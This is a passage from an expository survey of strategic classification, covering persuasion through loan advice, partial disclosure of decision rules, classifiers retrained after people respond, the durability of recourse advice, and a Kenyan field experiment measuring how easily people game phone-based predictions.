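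*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) finds ways for a persuader to get the full gain without a binding promise, but notes that this is usually impossible in other models that relax commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow had shown that a persuader can do this by publicly choosing how to gather the information, if others can verify the results. A rejected applicant can't verify a recommendation based on a secret rule, but an auditor with access to the rule and the bank's past recommendations could do so for her.

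The result also depends on the bank and the applicant sharing a prior. If the applicant thinks there is a 20% chance that the payment is decisive, a recommendation under the q = 3/7 policy raises her estimate to 37%, so she ignores it, even when paying would have won her the loan. An applicant who takes the advice at face value pays whenever the bank tells her to. A bank that knew this would tell her to pay every time, at an average loss to her of 0.2.

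Such mistakes are likely. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) cites ample evidence that people don't update their beliefs as the theory requires. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi et al., 2024) shows that people who misjudge how much each feature counts put too much effort into some features and too little into others. Their misplaced effort can help or harm the decision-maker.

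### Stating the result as well as the action

The bank could avoid most of these problems by telling the applicant both what to change and what decision she will get if she does. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, prove that such advice never leads people to make a change that harms them, and that the decision-maker can use it to bring about any change that doesn't harm the person. The applicant doesn't need a prior, because she can compare the promised result with her own costs. The paper assumes that she either follows the advice or changes nothing, and doesn't experiment with other changes.

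Another common form of explanation is a simplified model of the rule, which can mislead people. Suppose an insurer's explanation implies that a $200 tracking device will reduce a driver's premium by $300, when the real reduction is $100. If she buys the device, she loses $100. Vo and colleagues proved that a simplified model is safe for people, whatever their costs, only if it never overstates the benefit of a change that would help them. Popular explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP don't guarantee this.

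In the debt example, the bank has no reason of its own to state the result, because it gains from the applicant's uncertainty. If it did state the result, she would know when the payment was irrelevant and refuse to make it, so she would pay 30% of the time, as under full disclosure.

### Choosing which explanations to show

A bank can state results truthfully and still choose which route to acceptance each applicant hears about. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, study a bank that gives counterfactual explanations, each describing a set of features it would accept. To protect its trade secrets, the bank uses at most k different explanations for the whole population. Each rejected applicant sees one of them and knows nothing about the others.

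Suppose the bank breaks even on borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying, and an applicant has a 60% chance. One change would raise her chance to 82% and cost her 0.3, while another would raise it to 90% and cost her 0.8. Either is worth making for a loan she values at 1. The bank shows her only the second because it would make her a more profitable borrower, which leaves her with a net gain of 0.2 instead of 0.7. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez defend this choice by arguing that the larger improvement is likely to be better for her in the long run. They assume that the improvement is real, which Fokkema and colleagues call the compliant case.

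Finding the best k explanations is NP-hard. The bank can instead start with none and repeatedly add whichever explanation would increase its profit most. Because additional explanations bring diminishing returns, this method is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible result.

If the bank can change its rule as well as its explanations, it can earn more by rejecting some applicants it could profitably accept. An applicant with an 82% chance of repaying would already earn it a small profit. If she can make a change that raises her chance to 90%, the bank earns more by rejecting her and showing her that change as the explanation. In this case, offering recourse makes the rule stricter for her.

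Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested their methods by simulating people's responses, using data from LendingClub and from a bank's credit card customers. Both methods consistently earned more than keeping the rule secret or showing people the easiest changes. In the credit card data, better explanations alone led few people to improve, partly because people cannot change their history of late payments. Many more improved when the bank also adjusted its rule.

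In a further test, some people also saw a second explanation, picked at random, and followed whichever suited them better. The bank kept a significant advantage even when many people saw a second explanation. But people in this test could use the extra explanation only to find an easier way to improve, so the result does not contradict the case for withholding advice that other applicants could pretend to follow.

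The most profitable set of 32 explanations for the credit card customers concentrated on the larger age groups between 25 and 59 and did not account for the potential of people over 60 to improve. Reserving some explanations for each age group spread the improvement more evenly.

### A truthful list of possible rules

A bank can also give all applicants the same partial information instead of individual advice. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), the decision-maker publishes a list of possible rules that must include the real one. A lender that says it doesn't consider collateral in effect publishes a list of every rule that doesn't use collateral. Applicants start with a shared prior, discard the rules that aren't on the list and keep the relative odds of the rest unchanged. They then choose what to change by weighing their chance of acceptance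 against the money and effort the change would take.

In the cutoff example from earlier sections, applicants who start with a score of 0.5 or above are qualified, and raising a score by 0.1 costs half as much as acceptance is worth. Suppose the bank fixes its cutoff at 0.6, but applicants think all cutoffs from 0.5 to 0.75 are equally likely.

| What the bank says about the cutoff | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Average spending by qualified applicants |
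|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 10% | 0 |
| It is 0.6 | 10% | 0% | 0.05 |
| It is between 0.6 and 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 0.20 |

If the bank says nothing, a rise of 0.05 costs an applicant 0.25 and improves her chances by at most 20 percentage points, so nobody attempts one. Once she knows that the cutoff is between 0.6 and 0.7, the same rise within that range improves her chances by 50 points. Rising all the way to 0.7 is then worthwhile only for people who start at 0.5 or above. As a result, the bank approves every qualified applicant and no one else. Cohen and colleagues identify the best range to announce when applicants think every cutoff in some interval is equally likely. In cases like this one, announcing that range is better for the bank than disclosing the exact cutoff or disclosing nothing.

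Announcing this range has the same effect as publishing a cutoff of 0.7, so it helps only a bank that can't change its cutoff. Qualified people who start between 0.6 and 0.7 also work to reach 0.7, though they would have got their loans without that effort if the bank had said nothing. A truthful list can therefore leave some applicants worse off than silence.

Cohen and colleagues give an example of their own in which the bank gains from partial disclosure even though it has already chosen the best cutoff for full disclosure. Scores run from 0 to 2, people above 1.9 are qualified, acceptance is worth 1 and raising a score by an amount d costs d. The best cutoff to publish is 2, but everyone who starts above 1 then finds it worthwhile to reach it, so the bank is right only 55% of the time. Suppose instead that applicants think there is a 90% chance that the cutoff is 1.8 and a 10% chance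 that it is 2. Those who start between 0.9 and 1.8 raise their scores only to 1.8, because the last 0.2 would cost more than the extra 10% chance is worth. Only people who start above 1.9 find it worthwhile to go to 2. Since the real cutoff is 2, the bank accepts only these people and makes no errors.

The 45% of applicants who start between 0.9 and 1.8 all make the effort to reach 1.8, and the bank rejects every one of them. The result also depends heavily on how likely applicants think each cutoff is. If they thought there was a 30% chance that the cutoff was 2, everyone who started above 1 would aim for 2, and accuracy would fall back to 55%. And because the list includes every cutoff they already considered possible, the bank could get the same result by saying nothing. The example shows that applicants' partial knowledge can be better for a bank than full disclosure, but it doesn't show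 that giving them the list helps.

For scores and cutoffs like these, Cohen and colleagues also proved that no truthful list leads to fewer wrongful rejections than publishing the exact rule, whatever applicants believed beforehand. They assume that the cutoff is at least as strict as the real standard. Their result gives a regulator who cares most about qualified applicants a strong reason to prefer full disclosure. Disclosing nothing never leads to more wrongful acceptances than full disclosure, but a partial list sometimes leads to fewer than either.

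Long lists also make it harder for applicants to work out their best response. In general, the number of steps this takes can grow exponentially with the number of listed rules, even with only two features. The calculation is manageable if there are few features and the rules are simple, or if preparing for one test makes it easier to pass the others.

### Lists for applicants who want certainty

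In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, by Ivri Hikri and Nir Rosenfeld, the decision-maker again publishes a list of rules that includes the real one, but applicants neither know nor guess how likely each rule is to be the real one. They change their features only if it is worth the effort to reach a point that every listed rule would accept.

With two features, each applicant is a point on a plane, and each simple rule is a straight line with acceptance on one side. Every rule accepts the points in the area where the accepted sides overlap. Adding a rule can shrink this area but never enlarge it. Applicants outside it move to the nearest point on its edge if they are close enough, and otherwise stay where they are. The decision-maker then accepts those who already passed the real rule and those who could reach the overlap. The boundary around these people can have corners, even though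 every rule on the list is a straight line.

Hikri and Rosenfeld give the example of a firm whose coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, but not both. Suppose a candidate needs 0.7 in whichever skill the firm tests, and can move up to 0.2 on the map. The firm has privately decided to test problem-solving.

| Candidate's problem-solving and algorithms scores | If the firm names the test | If the firm lists both tests |
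|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.60 | Improves one skill and passes | Improves both skills and passes |
| 0.60 and 0.30 | Improves one skill and passes | Does nothing and fails |
| 0.75 and 0.30 | Does nothing and passes | Does nothing and passes |
| 0.75 and 0.60 | Does nothing and passes | Improves algorithms needlessly and passes |

If the firm wants people who are good at both, listing two tests keeps the first candidate and screens out the second. But it can't screen out the third, and it makes the fourth do unnecessary work.

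The gain comes from uncertainty about which features matter. Hikri and Rosenfeld proved that hiding only the cutoff has the same effect on who gets accepted as making features harder to change. In the cutoff example, announcing a range of 0.6 to 0.7 when the real cutoff is 0.6 is equivalent to publishing 0.6 and doubling the effort needed to game the rule. Hiding the cutoff can discourage gaming, but it can't make the rule more accurate than the best rule would be if nobody gamed it. Disclosing a list of rules that weigh the features differently can sometimes achieve that higher accuracy.

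The first test used artificial data with two features, in which people qualified either by meeting one condition or by meeting two others together. No single straight line could separate the qualified from the unqualified. The table shows how often each method was right after people had responded.

| How the rule was trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ignoring gaming | 62.9% |
| Anticipating gaming, one published rule | 88.4% |
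| Anticipating gaming, a list of two rules | 94.5% |
| Anticipating gaming, a list of three rules | 99.2% |

The rule that ignored gaming accepted unqualified people, while the single published rule wrongly rejected qualified ones and imposed a heavy burden. The list of three reduced both problems. But three straight lines were enough to describe who was qualified in this data, and Hikri and Rosenfeld had removed the people close to the boundary. The result shows that the mechanism can work, but it is weak evidence of how much a real decision-maker would gain.

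Their other test used American survey data to predict whether people in Alabama had a job. The system published a range for the weight of each feature, and a limit controlled how wide the ranges could be. Under a very tight limit, their method did no better than training a rule for full disclosure and adding the ranges afterwards. As the limit loosened, their method became more accurate and then levelled off, because the system stopped using the extra width. The accuracy of the simpler approach soon fell to 50%, no better than guessing, since half the people in the sample had jobs. A decision-maker therefore takes a risk if it designs a rule for full disclosure and then discloses it only vaguely.

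Hikri and Rosenfeld simulated the responses in this test too. They set how hard it was to change features so that roughly 10% to 40% of people would change theirs. The features included age, citizenship and parents' employment status, which people can't change to improve a prediction. The test shows how well the training method handles real patterns in data, but not how people react to vague rules.

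The assumption that candidates are extremely cautious also needs testing on people. For a candidate with 0.65 in problem-solving and 0.30 in algorithms, preparing for both tests would take more effort than the job is worth to her, so in this model she does nothing. But preparing for problem-solving alone would take effort equal to only a quarter of the job's value. If she thinks the two tests are equally likely, the gamble is worth taking, and she passes. Hikri and Rosenfeld say that their model suits people who would rather work for a guaranteed result than rely on luck. Even cautious candidates would stop preparing for both tests if they found out which one the firm uses. They might learn this from earlier candidates, much as applicants in Shao and colleagues' model learn from past rules.

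### What a regulator could limit

A decision-maker with complete freedom over its list could publish the real rule alongside its exact opposite. No one can satisfy both, so applicants would change nothing, and the list would be technically truthful but have the same effect as complete secrecy. Hikri and Rosenfeld therefore suggest that a regulator limit how ambiguous the list can be and let the decision-maker choose freely within that limit. The regulator could cap the number of rules on the list or the width of the ranges. It could also require every listed rule to agree broadly with the real one, so that effort aimed at any of them also raises the applicant's score under the real rule.

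A looser cap on the number of listed rules can reduce the social burden, meaning the effort or money qualified people would need to satisfy every listed rule. Adding a rule while keeping the others the same can never lower this burden, but a decision-maker allowed a longer list may choose different rules, including a more lenient real one. In a simulation with bell-shaped data, the burden fell at first as the permitted list grew, then rose moderately. Accuracy generally kept improving, so a decision-maker that cared only about accuracy would tend to choose a longer list than the one that minimized the burden. To find the cap that minimizes the burden, a regulator would need to know how applicants' features vary and how much effort or money it takes to change them.

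Recommendations need a different limit. In the debt example, a regulator could require at least three quarters of the payments the bank recommends to be decisive. The bank would then have to lower q to 1/7, and the applicant would keep two thirds of the benefit that full disclosure would give her. The regulator could enforce this only if it could see the secret rule and check past recommendations against it.

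## Theory: rules that are retrained after people respond

In most of the models so far, the bank judges applicants by the same rule that they responded to. But a bank that uses machine learning often retrains its classifier on recent cases every few months, after applicants have already changed their features in response to the old version. Applicants then respond to the new version and the bank retrains again, so it never makes the lasting commitment that the basic model assumes.

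### Stable rules and optimal rules

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of this cycle. It calls a prediction performative if the prediction influences the thing it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction.

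Let L(θ′, θ) be the average loss of a rule θ′ on the data that people produce when the bank uses the rule θ. A rule can then be good in two ways.

- θ is stable if L(θ, θ) ≤ L(θ′, θ) for every other rule θ′. No other rule does better on the data that θ produces.
- θ is optimal if L(θ, θ) ≤ L(θ′, θ′) for every other rule θ′. No other rule does better once people have responded to it.

The optimal rule in the Stackelberg game is the one that does best after people respond to it. But a bank that keeps choosing the best rule for its latest data compares rules using data that people produced in response to its current rule. It can therefore settle only on a stable rule, meaning one that is best for the data people produce in response to it.

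The stable rule can differ from the rule with the lowest squared error. Suppose that 70% of people in one group would repay and 30% in another group of the same size. For every 10 points by which the bank's prediction differs from 50%, the real repayment rate moves 2 points in the same direction. The stable rule predicts 75% and 25%, which match the real rates. The rule with the lowest squared error predicts 83% and 17%, while the real rates are 77% and 23%. Its error is lower despite this mismatch because its predictions push the groups' repayment rates further apart, which makes each person's outcome easier to predict.

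Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining quickly reaches a single stable rule if people's responses aren't too sensitive to changes in the rule, and if the loss is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough around its minimum. Each update then changes the data less than the last, so the updates shrink. Under similar conditions, the stable rule is close to the optimal one. In a simulation with the credit records of 18,357 people, who could change three of their ten features, retraining settled within a few rounds when people responded weakly and never settled when they responded strongly.

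Outside these conditions, a stable rule can be much worse than the optimal one. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) proposes adding a penalty to the training objective so that retraining ends at the optimal rule.

### The cutoff example under retraining

A bank that simply counts wrong decisions doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem. Suppose such a bank faces the applicants in the cutoff example, where those who start at 0.5 or above are qualified and nobody will game their score by more than 0.2. The bank eventually learns whether each applicant was qualified, including those it rejected. It changes its cutoff only when it estimates from its data that another would produce fewer errors.

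The bank starts with a cutoff of 0.5, and a fifth of applicants, all of them unqualified, raise their scores to exactly 0.5. Based on these data, a slightly higher cutoff appears to remove all the errors. The bank raises the cutoff to 0.51, but unqualified applicants raise their scores to 0.51 as well, and the bank still wrongly accepts 19% of applicants. It retrains again, and the cutoff keeps rising gradually.

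| Current cutoff | Errors after people respond | Errors the bank expects from a slightly higher cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 15% | 5% |
| 0.60 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 20% |

Half of the applicants clustered at 0.6 are qualified, so the bank sees no gain in rejecting them and keeps the cutoff there. It still misjudges 10% of applicants, although it would misjudge none if it committed to a cutoff of 0.7. The bank can't learn this from its data, which show how many of the current applicants a higher cutoff would misjudge but not where applicants' scores would move in response.

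The stable cutoffs, from 0.6 to 0.7, are the same ones that simultaneous play can settle on, so the result depends on where the bank starts. If it starts at 0.7, it can stay there. If it starts at 0.75, it finds it has rejected qualified people between 0.5 and 0.55, drops its cutoff to 0.5 and begins the climb. A real lender seldom learns about the people it rejected, so it would not discover this mistake and would stay at 0.75.

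Qualified applicants are better off if the bank gets stuck at 0.6, where the social burden is a quarter of what it is at 0.7.

### Who moves first

If a bank retrains its model much faster than applicants can adapt, the applicants in effect move first. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* gives the example of a spam filter that retrains every couple of hours while spammers change their emails once a week. A spammer does better to choose an email that will still get through after the filter has reacted than one that only beats today's filter. Groups of ride-sharing drivers have used the same logic by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logging back on.

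The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a decision-maker who updates slowly ends up with the same result as if it had moved first, while one who updates quickly ends up with the same result as if it had moved second. In one case where both sides prefer that the applicants move first, the decision-maker predicts an outcome from a feature that every applicant can inflate by up to 2 units.

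| Who leads | How much people inflate the feature | Weight the decision-maker gives it | Rise in each person's predicted outcome | Squared error due to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Applicants | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The feature would have a weight of 1 if nobody inflated it. Applicants who move first limit how much they inflate it because they know that more gaming would make the decision-maker lower that weight. The feature therefore stays useful, and these applicants gain more from each unit of effort.

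This result requires applicants to act together. Once the weight is 0.5, any one person could inflate the feature by 2 units instead of 1 and raise her prediction by 1 instead of 0.5, but if everybody did this the benefit would disappear. Drivers in a group chat may be able to coordinate, but strangers applying for loans probably can't. The example also uses a prediction formula with no constant term. If the formula had one, the decision-maker could subtract the same amount from everybody and undo the gaming completely.

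The paper proves a similar result for logistic regression, a common type of classifier, when only unqualified people game it. But a decision-maker doesn't always gain by following. In the cutoff example, the bank can already avoid all errors by committing to a cutoff of 0.7.

### Applicants who plan ahead

When a business applies for credit every quarter, its behaviour now affects the rule it will face after the bank retrains. It might avoid gaming while the bank is learning, so that the bank settles on a lenient cutoff, then start gaming once it has. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies applicants who give up something today to mislead the decision-maker in this way.

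Their remedy is for the decision-maker to react more slowly. Suppose that an applicant can gain at most 1 in any round and values a gain in the next round at γ times the same gain now. If the bank waits D rounds before using what it has observed, she can gain at most

γᴰ/(1 − γ)

by misleading it. With γ = 0.9, this limit is 9 if the bank waits one round and about 0.1 if it waits 44. She will then do nearly what is best for her in the current round, and the bank can learn from her behaviour as long as its method tolerates small deviations.

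The delay slows learning, but not drastically. Haghtalab and colleagues prove an upper limit on the bank's extra losses that grows with the fourth root of 1/(1 − γ), so the limit is about three times as high for applicants with γ = 0.99 as for those who care only about the present.

This need not conflict with the case for fast updating, because Haghtalab and colleagues measure success against the result of committing to the best rule. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* identifies situations in which the decision-maker can beat that result by following. In other situations, slow updating is safer, and it also gives applicants more time to act on advice before the rule changes.

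### Why recourse expires

Suppose the bank in the cutoff example tells an applicant with a score of 0.45 that she needs 0.5. She spends 0.25 to get there, but by the time she reapplies, the bank has raised the cutoff to 0.55. It rejects her again, even though its advice was correct when she received it.

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, tested how often advice might fail after a classifier is retrained. They trained a classifier on one set of data, generated advice for the people it rejected, trained a new classifier on a later or corrected set, and checked whether it would accept people who had followed the advice. The share of advice that failed ranged from 0% to 100%. On American bail records from 1978 and 1980, at least 97% of the advice failed with logistic regression, whichever method generated it, while less than 1% failed with random forests,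 which combine many decision trees. But with corrected German credit data, more than a third of the advice failed with random forests.

Most of the new classifiers were at least as accurate as the old ones, so a bank could not detect the problem by monitoring accuracy. But some of the tests are a poor guide to lending. One trained the first classifier on 129 students in Jordan and the second on 122 in Kuwait, which is a much bigger change than most banks would make in a single update.

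Rawal and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the easier advice is to follow, the more likely it is to stop working when the rule changes. The easiest change takes an applicant only just past the cutoff, so even a small shift in the cutoff can leave her on the wrong side.

One solution is to recommend that people make a larger change. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, search a range of small changes to the classifier for the one that would most undermine the advice, then adjust the advice so that it still works after that change. They repeat this until the advice stops changing. The table shows their results for logistic regression.

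| Data | Standard advice still valid after the update | Robust advice still valid | Cost of robust advice relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit records, after corrections | 54% | 94% | 3.1 times |
| Californian small business loans, later period | 31% | 98% | 0.9 times |
| Portuguese students, different school | 29% | 67% | 1.3 times |

Upadhyay and colleagues describe the extra effort required by robust advice as modest, which doesn't fit the results on the credit records. A second standard method gave advice that required less than half as much effort as the robust advice on all three datasets, though it also often stopped working after the rule was retrained.

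In the cutoff example, robust advice would be to reach 0.6, where retraining stops. Following it would cost the applicant at 0.45 0.75 instead of 0.25. For someone at 0.35, it would cost 1.25, which is more than the loan is worth to her, so the bank would have no useful advice for her.

### Advice that undermines itself

The updates in these experiments had nothing to do with the advice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows that advice can also cause the change that makes it invalid. In its example, a company that screens software engineers advises rejected applicants either to earn a master's degree or to be more active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree teaches people to program, so later classifiers will probably keep rewarding it. GitHub activity is easy to fake with tools that post changes automatically. If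 many people use these tools, the company's next classifier will learn to ignore the activity, and applicants still following the advice will have wasted their time.

The cutoff example gives the same result if each applicant's score is her chance of repaying and a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns. Suppose the bank advises people to reach 0.5. If their chances of repaying rise with their scores, those at the cutoff repay half the time, so the bank has no reason to move the cutoff and the advice stays valid. If only their scores change, they repay 40% of the time on average. The bank then raises the cutoff, and keeps raising it after each new round of advice until it reaches 0.6.

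Even advice to change a real cause of skill can become invalid if the company chooses whom to advise based on mere signs of skill. People it tells to take a degree because of their low GitHub activity may be weaker programmers than other graduates whose files now look the same. Once there are enough of them, a retrained classifier may reject files like theirs. In the paper's experiments, advice aimed only at acceptance often became invalid, even when it accounted for how features affect one another, while advice to change only real causes mostly remained valid.

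Advice can also fail when the number of places is fixed. If a university with ten places tells twelve rejected applicants to match the score of the tenth-best student, and all of them do, it has to turn some away even if its classifier never changes. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) addresses this kind of competition by training a system to anticipate how advice will shift the threshold and to give recommendations that should remain valid for a chosen period, so that applicants have time to follow them.

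### Promising to honour old advice

Rawal and colleagues argue that a decision-maker must be able to keep the promise its advice implies, or it will lose credibility. The simplest way is to accept anyone who followed the bank's advice, whatever the current classifier predicts. In the example above, this costs the bank nothing on average if people really improved. If they only changed their scores, the bank must keep lending to people who repay 40% of the time, and its average loss per loan is a fifth of what it earns on a repaid one. A bank that knows its advice leads to real improvement can therefore afford a guarantee, and its willingness to offer one is some evidence that the advice is good.

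The bank may also be able to keep its promises through its choice of classifier. Retraining can usually produce many classifiers that are about equally accurate but classify some people differently. Most research on robust advice treats the choice among them as random and makes applicants prepare for all of them. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) suggests that the bank should instead choose one that keeps as much of its past advice valid as possible.

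A second argument for reducing the burden on applicants is that robust advice often requires more of people from smaller groups. Ganesh and colleagues proved that highly robust advice, which must hold up under many possible classifiers, has to direct people to combinations of features where past successes clearly outnumber failures. These combinations mostly reflect how the majority succeeds, so following the advice means becoming more like the majority, and people from smaller groups often have to change more to do so. Ganesh and colleagues supported their argument with 7,020 experimental runs on 39 datasets.

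If one past applicant followed the advice she was given and each acceptable classifier has an independent 70% chance of accepting her, a bank with three to choose from has a 97% chance of finding one that does. With thousands of such applicants, no single classifier is likely to accept them all. This approach also fails when people have learned to fake the recommended change. Classifiers that still reward GitHub activity would then be less accurate than the others, so the company would have to accept lower accuracy to keep its promise.

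### When some people do not respond

The stable cutoff of 0.6 depends on every applicant responding exactly as the model predicts. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt proved in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) that, in a setting like this one, no stable cutoff exists if a randomly chosen share of people, however small, never change their features.

Suppose that 10% of applicants in the cutoff example always keep their original scores. The cutoff climbs from 0.5 as before, but the bank now sees a few people with scores between 0.5 and the current cutoff who didn't respond, all of them qualified. At about 0.595, enough of the applicants gathered at the cutoff are qualified that the bank would rather accept them. It then lowers the cutoff to 0.5, so that it also stops rejecting the qualified people who didn't respond. The gaming returns and the cycle repeats,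 with the bank's error rate varying between about 10% and 18%.

Retraining would also move the bank away from the best cutoff it could commit to. At a cutoff of 0.7, this bank has an error rate of only 2%, and all the errors are rejections of qualified people who didn't respond. Its data suggest that lowering the cutoff to 0.5 would remove these errors, but if the bank does so, 18% of applicants get approved by gaming the rule.

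The cycle arises because everyone who responds to the rule stops exactly at the cutoff, so none of them end up just below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that real scores rarely follow this pattern. American credit scores from 2003 showed no jump at 620, a common cutoff for the best loans, although lenders also used other information and other cutoffs. Field evidence also shows that people who know the rule may overshoot the cutoff or fall short of it.

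Assuming exact response also leads to an unnecessarily strict rule. Jagadeesan and colleagues compared this standard model with a broad class of alternatives in which people never spend more than acceptance is worth and a lower cutoff never hurts anyone's chances. Under mild assumptions, the standard model produces a cutoff at least as high as any of the alternatives, and so the greatest social burden. If 60% of applicants in the example never changed their scores, a cutoff of 0.7 would misjudge 12% of applicants, while a cutoff of 0.5 would misjudge only 8%. A bank that used the standard model would make more errors and burden qualified people unnecessarily.

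In their alternative, called noisy response, each person makes the best response to a slightly wrong version of the rule, and the mistakes average to zero across the population. This resembles the guessing when a bank keeps its rule secret, but here people make mistakes even when the rule is published, perhaps because they misunderstand it or can't fully control their features.

In a simple version, half of the applicants aim 0.05 too low and the other half aim 0.05 too high. A published cutoff of 0.7 then misjudges 12.5% of applicants, while any cutoff from 0.5 to 0.65 misjudges 7.5%. The bank therefore loses no accuracy by choosing 0.5, which imposes no burden on qualified people.

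If the mistakes instead follow a bell curve, people's scores spread out smoothly around the cutoff. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that there is then always a cutoff that the bank can't improve by small adjustments, even if some people don't respond at all. In their simulations, people's mistakes greatly reduced the swings caused by retraining, and the best cutoff fell as the mistakes grew. They suggest that a decision-maker could estimate the size of these mistakes by surveying people about the rule, without first trying out bad rules on them.

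Noisy response is still an assumption about behaviour, because it treats mistakes as unbiased and equally large for everybody. People who learn about a rule from the same friends or website are likely to make the same mistake, so a bank would need to know the direction of that mistake as well as its size.

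## Experiments with people who are told a rule or kept in the dark

Most of the evidence comes from simulated applicants, who respond to a rule exactly as a formula specifies. Real people may misunderstand a rule or decide that responding to it isn't worth the trouble. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports a field experiment in Nairobi in which an app paid 1,557 people according to what their phone use suggested about them. Only some participants saw the rule behind the payments. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* is an earlier version of the same study.

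### Paying people for how they use their phones

The app imitated digital credit, in which lenders use machine learning to turn someone's phone use into a credit score. About 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding around that time. Borrowers and criminals both have a reason to find out what raises a score. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in one day.

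Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app instead paid people for appearing to have a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers had asked participants their incomes at enrollment, so they could check how far each payment was from the correct amount. The correct amount rose with income, up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, or about $10.

Each week, participants received one of these offers:

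- **Control:** The app paid a fixed amount, whatever people did with their phones. These weeks showed their normal behaviour.
- **Single behaviour:** The app paid a randomly chosen rate for one action, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. Sometimes it deducted money for the action instead.
- **Prediction:** The app paid up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed, for example, that the participant was a high earner.

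In the prediction weeks, the researchers randomly chose which rule the app used and how much of it each participant saw. Some participants knew only what the app was predicting. Others saw the whole formula in plain language, along with a calculator that showed how much they would earn for different behaviour. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) gives an example of a formula that paid 200 shillings, plus 5 for every ten calls made, minus 1 for every ten texts sent, and minus 1 for every ten texts sent or received in the evening.

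### Measuring how hard it is to game a rule

The researchers used the single-behaviour weeks to estimate the cost function, which earlier models simply assume. In their model, changing a behaviour by d from its normal level costs a person cd²/2, where c is larger for behaviour that is harder to change. If the app pays β for each unit, the person does best to change the behaviour by

d = β/c

The researchers could therefore calculate c from what people did. If paying 1 US cent (about one shilling) per text leads people to send 29 more texts a week, c must be 1/29, or about 0.035.

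| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions per week if each earns 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

People could change their texts more easily than their calls, and what they sent more easily than what they received. The individual estimates are rough. A simpler calculation gave about 25 extra texts for each cent, with a margin of error that included zero. But the responses across all the behaviours were much too strong to be due to chance. People also reacted less to deductions than to payments, a difference the formula doesn't allow for.

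A participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their behaviour twice as easily as one at the 10th. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found gaming only about 9% easier on average.

A lender may not be able to run an experiment like this before it sets a rule, so Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, 13 of them experts, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The predictions correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). They implied that calls were 1.4 times as hard to change as texts, but in the experiment calls were about 14 times as hard. Yet in a simulation for income, a rule based on these guesses gave about four fifths of the improvement that the measured costs gave. For intelligence, measured with a standard puzzle test, the guesses gave no improvement.

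### A rule that allows for gaming

A standard rule sets a fixed amount α and a weight β so that the payment α + βx comes as close as possible to the right payment y. It treats x, the person's normal behaviour, as fixed. The adjusted rule replaces x with what the person will do in response, and so minimizes the average of

(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

The weight β appears twice because raising it makes the behaviour count for more and gives people more reason to change that behaviour. The rules in the experiment applied the same idea to up to three behaviours at once.

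Gaming doesn't harm this kind of prediction if everyone games equally. If all participants sent 29 extra texts, the app could subtract 29 from each person's total. Errors arise when some people game more than others, because the app can't distinguish someone who normally texts a lot from someone who is texting for the money.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that normal behaviour x has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and equals the right payment y. Half of the population can't game, and c is 0.5 for the other half.

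| Rule | Weight on the behaviour | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, before anyone games | 1 | 0 |
| Standard, after people respond | 1 | 2.00 |
| Standard, minus the average amount of gaming | 1 | 1.00 |
| Same payment for everyone | 0 | 1.00 |
| Adjusted for gaming | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Under the standard rule, half of the people inflate their behaviour by 2 units. Subtracting the average inflation of 1 from everyone still leaves each person's payment wrong by 1, so the rule is no better than paying everyone the same. The adjusted rule reduces the weight, which loses some real information but also reduces gaming. Halving the weight cuts the distortion in payments to a quarter, because people game half as much and each unit counts for half as much.

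In the experiment, the adjusted rule for income put about three quarters less weight on outgoing texts than the standard rule did, but only about an eighth less on outgoing calls. But easily changed behaviour should not always get less weight. If the people who are good at gaming the rule also tend to have higher incomes, the adjusted rule can use their gaming as a clue to their income.

Björkegren and colleagues also used the measured costs to simulate two common defences. Leaving out the behaviours that were easiest to game removed useful information, and in some cases made predictions worse. The standard rule, when repeatedly retrained, nearly matched the adjusted rule after about four rounds, but then its performance declined. The retrained rule for predicting intelligence eventually became less accurate than the original.

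### What disclosure cost

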